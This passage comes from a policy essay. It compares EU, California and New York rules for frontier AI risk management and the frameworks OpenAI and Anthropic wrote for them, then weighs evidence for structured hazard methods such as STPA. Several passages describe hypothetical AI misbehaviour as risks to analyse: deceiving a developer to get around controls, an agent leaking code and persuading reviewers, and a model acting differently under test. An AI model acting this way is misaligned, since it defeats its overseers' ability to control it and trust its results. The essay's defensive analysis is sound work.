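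| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A structured search, plus four compulsory risks | No search; the law defines catastrophic risk |
| Thresholds | Measurable levels, with reasons and a safety margin | The company describes its own |
| Responsibility | Four roles, from the board to audit | Governance practices of the company's choice |
| Reporting incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
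| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

California's law and the EU code differ in which incidents companies must report, as well as in their deadlines. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, a serious cyberattack involving the model is enough to require a report.

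Only California's Attorney General can bring a case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI laws, but the objection is fair. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require them, and it protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents.

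### New York and proposals elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline is shorter and the fines are higher than California's, which gives the state somewhat more leverage, but companies will still choose their own thresholds and how they look for risks.

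Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In Britain, the parliamentary committee report *Guardrails for growth* calls for somebody to define the acceptable level of risk, which the EU and California have both left to the companies.

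### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in response

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for the new laws and kept their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework in California and the public summary of the framework it must give the AI Office.

The laws have made OpenAI's list of risks longer. The new document adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and a broader category for loss of control to the risks tracked in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. It also lowers the severity threshold from thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

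OpenAI's longer list isn't evidence of a more systematic search, because its four categories are exactly the EU's four compulsory risks. It describes two of them in almost the same words as the code. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" and a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on outside advice. It doesn't set out the steps, so another team couldn't repeat the search. Nor does OpenAI mention in the document finding any other risks.

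OpenAI gives reasons for concentrating on biological and chemical weapons within the CBRN category. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and material that is hard to get, and OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Readers can at least dispute these reasons, but OpenAI doesn't explain its treatment of fraud, which falls between two categories. It defines manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and elections, and its loss of control category includes theft only if the model acts autonomously.

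The document also seems to fall short of the EU code on manipulation, because the code requires measurable levels for all four risks. OpenAI publishes three levels each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a released model works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. Even if that is true, the code allows companies to replace measurable levels with other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

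The public document mostly assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details. It doesn't name an owner for any category of risk, or an executive whose job is to challenge the people running research and products.

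Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems, and sorts models into tiers for these risks. On cyberattacks, the legal document again goes further than the voluntary policy, which had left them as a subject for continuing study. Both companies' experience suggests that a law can quickly add risks to a framework by naming them. Getting a company to look for risks that nobody has named is harder, and if the EU code has achieved this, the evidence is in reports that only the AI Office can read in full.

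### Whether fines reward vague promises

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. A company can also keep two documents, with the minimum in the legal framework and its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one. OpenAI says its legal document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go further. California's fine for breaking a framework may therefore apply only to the less demanding document.

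The law can still apply to the voluntary framework, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If OpenAI claimed to follow the *Preparedness Framework* and didn't, the Attorney General could enforce that rule against it. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so the rule is better suited to deliberate lies than to commitments the company meant to keep but didn't.

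The law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. A company that published only a one-page promise to act responsibly would break the law, because it would not have described its thresholds or safeguards. How much detail is enough is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists this among the choices California still has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort through incident reports.

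A $1 million fine may be too small to push companies into writing vague policies, since it is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the full law covers. If so, it is also too small to make them obey the law. The publicity from an official finding would probably hurt them more than the fine, but they can avoid that too by keeping their policies vague.

Singer and colleagues defend the law on different grounds, as a way to gather evidence for later policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". The companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the results, and then checks their claims. On this view, a vague framework does less damage, because a company must still publish summaries of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. Singer and colleagues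 also accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its conclusions don't particularly favor either company.

The defence works only if the state actually verifies, and California cut back verification when it dropped the audits. A vague framework also leaves less to verify, because a published test result shows little about how well a company manages risk if there is no target to compare it with.

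The EU avoids part of the problem because it judges companies against the Act and not only against their own promises. A vague threshold doesn't protect a company if the AI Office decides that the threshold isn't measurable. California could adopt the code's requirement for measurable thresholds without adopting the rest of the code. Leaving one out would then be a violation in itself, which would give lawyers a reason to include one.

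## How well structured methods work, and where they fail

The EU's code of practice calls for companies to search for risks in a structured way. A company that has relied on workshops and expert advice should want evidence that structured methods find hazards that these miss. There is little such evidence, and it comes mainly from software services, chemical plants and nuclear power. Most of it concerns STPA, the method that treats accidents as failures of control.

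### What Google found

Google's pilot of STPA comes closest to showing how well structured methods work, because its engineers had mostly protected its services by setting reliability targets and studying past failures rather than by formal hazard analysis. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, published details of the pilot in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in Google's systems. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

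That is a good result for less than ten months of one person's time. But the figure is a judgement made with hindsight, when it is easier to see what would have stopped an incident. The pilot also had no comparison group. Two other engineers might have found some of the same defects in five months of reading the designs without STPA.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports that Google's later analyses with the method took only weeks of engineers' time each and uncovered "hundreds of scenarios" in some of the company's most complex systems. The paper illustrates the method with an outage from 2021. Google runs software that reduces a service's allowance of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than it has. This software received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a smaller allowance. A built-in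 delay of several weeks was supposed to give staff time to object, but nobody was notified, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

Engineers had worked hard on the calculation that adjusts allowances but paid less attention to the usage figures it relied on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they often see people understand a system's commands better than the information behind them. The committee in the fraud example had the same problem. It knew that monitoring stopped 82% of mock campaigns, but not that the tests covered only direct accounts.

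The outage illustrates STPA well, but it doesn't test the method, because the engineers who described it knew how it ended. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) describes another success at Google, in which STPA revealed critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed. A count of the outages in systems that Google had already analysed with STPA would be more informative than either example.

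### Comparisons between structured methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method on each system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the students identified.

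| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students reported about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but they also took 23% longer, so some of the advantage may reflect extra work. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that they cover only what the students reported. A danger that every group overlooked would not lower any method's score. The count also gives equal weight to trivial and vital requirements.

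Newer methods don't always do better. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 participants from industry and academia tried both the traditional fault tree and a newer form, and the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly between the two.

Professionals have also compared STPA with HAZOP, the step-by-step study that uses guidewords. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison so far. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team examined its system for removing carbon dioxide and produced 436 actions. Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps, but the team still missed a requirement to cut off a gas supply when another part of the plant shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. STPA specialists who knew nothing about the fire later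 analysed the same system, using only the design information available before the plant opened.

The fire shows that experts can follow a good method carefully, produce hundreds of findings and still miss something important. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better, because the researchers compared the methods on a plant where HAZOP had already failed. On that hazard, STPA could only do as well or better. A fairer comparison would include plants that had an accident after an STPA analysis. Leveson, who originated STPA, argues that other published comparisons are unfair to STPA because they often match HAZOP experts against STPA beginners on very simple systems.

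Koivisto (2025) found STPA less useful in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which applied it to the backup cooling for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant already had an FMEA listing 40 ways in which components could fail. STPA found all 40 and described operators' mistakes in more detail than the existing risk model, but Koivisto concluded that it offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The result may be due as much to the cooling system as to STPA. Operators control the system by hand, which leaves little room for the unexpected interactions between software and people that STPA is designed to find, whereas an AI company has many more of them.

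The Electric Power Research Institute compared hazard analysis methods for digital controls in nuclear plants and concluded that no single method was enough.

None of these comparisons included a group that simply discussed what could go wrong. They give some reason to choose one structured method over another, but they can't show how much an AI company would gain by replacing its workshops.

### Whether separate teams find the same hazards

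If a search is systematic, a second team should arrive at much the same list. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that introduced STPA to 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The staff found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The paper concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results. This conclusion is based on workshops, discussions and surveys, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of lists from teams that worked separately.

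The commission's staff also noted that an analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it, and that the commission had no specific criteria for judging the analysts or their results. The EU's AI Office could face the same problem, because it has to judge companies' searches for risks with much less experience than a nuclear regulator.

Thomas and colleagues also found that people need to practise STPA with an expert's help, as well as read about it, to become proficient. Mistakes in the map of who controls what are especially serious, because analysts examine only the people and systems on it. Koivisto also noticed that the number of scenarios depends on how readily an analyst merges similar causes, so a total such as Google's "hundreds" is weak evidence of how thorough a search was.

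The fraud company could measure its own consistency by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team lists 20 ways for scammers to get past monitoring, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 25. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and the same calculation gives:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

That suggests about five routes that neither team found. If only three routes appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and the company would know that it had much more searching to do. Both estimates are probably too low, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things. But the exercise takes little effort and gives the company at least some evidence of how many routes it has missed.

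### Trials on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues showed that analysts could use STPA on three AI systems narrower than frontier ones. Mylius tried it on a frontier system, though only on paper. The scenario was an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it and might send the company's code to outsiders. Mylius started with 18 hazards and followed one in detail.

Some of the causes that emerged had little to do with the model's abilities. Security staff might notice an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because managers wanted to finish urgent research. A test of the model's abilities would be unlikely to reveal this problem. The agent might also persuade a human reviewer that its work was safe.

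Mylius compared these causes with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that a longer analysis added to it. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have revealed the same causes. The method still needs a trial on a real system, and Mylius proposes one that would cost very little for an AI company that spends billions on computing. The company would give one or two people a single threat to analyse, record what the work cost, and compare their findings with the hazards it had already identified.

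Language models might further reduce the effort these methods require. Mylius argues that a structured method breaks the analysis into small, clearly defined tasks, which suit a language model better than an open-ended request to think of dangers. This is plausible, but Mylius has not demonstrated it. He also cites researchers who advise treating language models' contributions to safety arguments as experimental until they are proven valid.

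In the fraud example, a model could quickly list ways each of the committee's decisions might go wrong. But it couldn't take into account that resellers keep complaints to themselves unless somebody gave it that information. Several copies of one model would also tend to miss the same risks, so a company shouldn't count them as separate teams.

Very little of this evidence bears directly on frontier AI. Of these studies, only Mylius's worked example is about a frontier system, and nobody has checked its scenarios against a real deployment. The case for using structured methods at AI companies therefore rests mostly on analogy with other complicated systems that combine people and software. Google's services are a reasonable analogy, except that frontier AI systems may try to persuade the people reviewing them.

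### Risks that are on nobody's list

Even the best search will miss some risks, and some critics think AI companies ignore this. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that companies guard against the dangers they have listed and treat everything else as negligible without showing that it is. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but the views are their own.

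Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, improves the detector, and takes precautions against mines it can't find. They think companies' safety frameworks make some attempt to avoid the risks they can detect, do less to improve detection, and largely ignore precautions against risks they can't detect.

Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Yet the same policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic didn't understand the subject well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that this lack of understanding doesn't justify the omission, though evidence that the risk was small would have.

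They want companies to estimate the chance that they have failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, that their tests have missed one, and that no adequate safeguard exists, as well as the risk that remains after all safeguards. A company should stop if the total risk to society exceeds the expected benefits. Anthropic has since begun to assess absolute risk in its Risk Reports, though in words rather than numbers.

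Better risk identification would answer part of this criticism. A company that followed a taxonomy and recorded its exclusions would have had to confront the gap on persuasion. But even a more thorough search can still miss risks, so the company also needs to allow for what it hasn't found. The fraud company estimates its risk at 0.8% and will accept 1%, which leaves 0.2 percentage points for all unlisted routes. If it thinks those routes could together add half as much risk as the listed ones, the total is 1.2% and it should wait.

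Nobody can check such an allowance properly, and a company keen to release its product could choose a small one. Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering means putting a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and revising it as knowledge improves. I agree that a stated guess is better than an implied allowance of zero. But the guess would be among the weakest figures in a safety case, and a company shouldn't rely on it alone.

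Some safeguards work against threats that nobody has identified. The fraud company could limit how many new people each customer's assistant may call in a day, which would reduce losses even from a scam nobody had imagined. Collman and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear plants, where backup systems often let operators recover from several unprecedented failures at once.

Some people believe that, with current knowledge, building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. For the most extreme risks, neither a longer list nor a larger allowance would satisfy them. They would see little value in a better risk register except as a way to persuade companies to stop.

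### Other objections to borrowing these methods

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in frontier AI risk management into three types: those where researchers have not agreed on the science, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it. The distinction is useful here because only some of the common objections to structured methods are reasons to doubt the methods themselves.

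Frontier AI has no long accident record to learn from, but this matters less for finding hazards than for ranking them. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant worked from the plant's design and their own experience before it opened. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best guide when data is scarce and the possible harm is severe. But Koivisto found that STPA has no built-in way to rank its scenarios, so a company with hundreds of scenarios and few past accidents could easily fix the wrong ones first. The incidents of 2026 are the beginning of a record, and companies could use them to check their priorities.

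A model that behaves differently when tested is a harder problem. Suppose the fraud company's assistant recognised that it was in a controlled trial and was less persuasive than it would be with real victims. The company would underestimate the danger, as would every analysis that used the result. The company could use STPA to find which decisions depend on that one test, then look for a second source of evidence, such as reports from banks after a limited release. But no method of hazard analysis can make the test trustworthy. That requires scientific progress, and until then companies should treat a reassuring test result as weak evidence.

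Critics also worry that models change faster than analysts can work. Leveson's account of a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows how an analysis goes out of date. Tests had originally shown that a catalyst did not react with another chemical in the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites without causing an explosion, yet the designers and operators at Moerdijk still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

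Leveson's remedy is to write down the assumptions behind an analysis and watch for signs that they no longer hold. This suits AI companies because some assumptions last much longer than others. The fraud company's reseller problem will remain whichever model it sells, but its estimate of how persuasive the assistant is may be out of date after the next update. Analysts could then redo that estimate without repeating the work on resellers. They would also have to watch for changes made outside the company, because a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

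The last worry is that a full risk register gives people a false sense of safety. This is reasonable, given that 436 HAZOP actions did not prevent a fire. Leveson also cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan. The inquiry found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for ways the aircraft might be unsafe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could use a register in the same way.

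But a company without a register can be just as overconfident, and it has less to check its confidence against. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry distinguishes risks that a company has formally documented from those it did not expect. After an accident or near miss, investigators try to move risks from the second group to the first. An AI company could do the same and publish how many of its incidents involved hazards missing from its register. If half of them did, a long register would be little reason for confidence.
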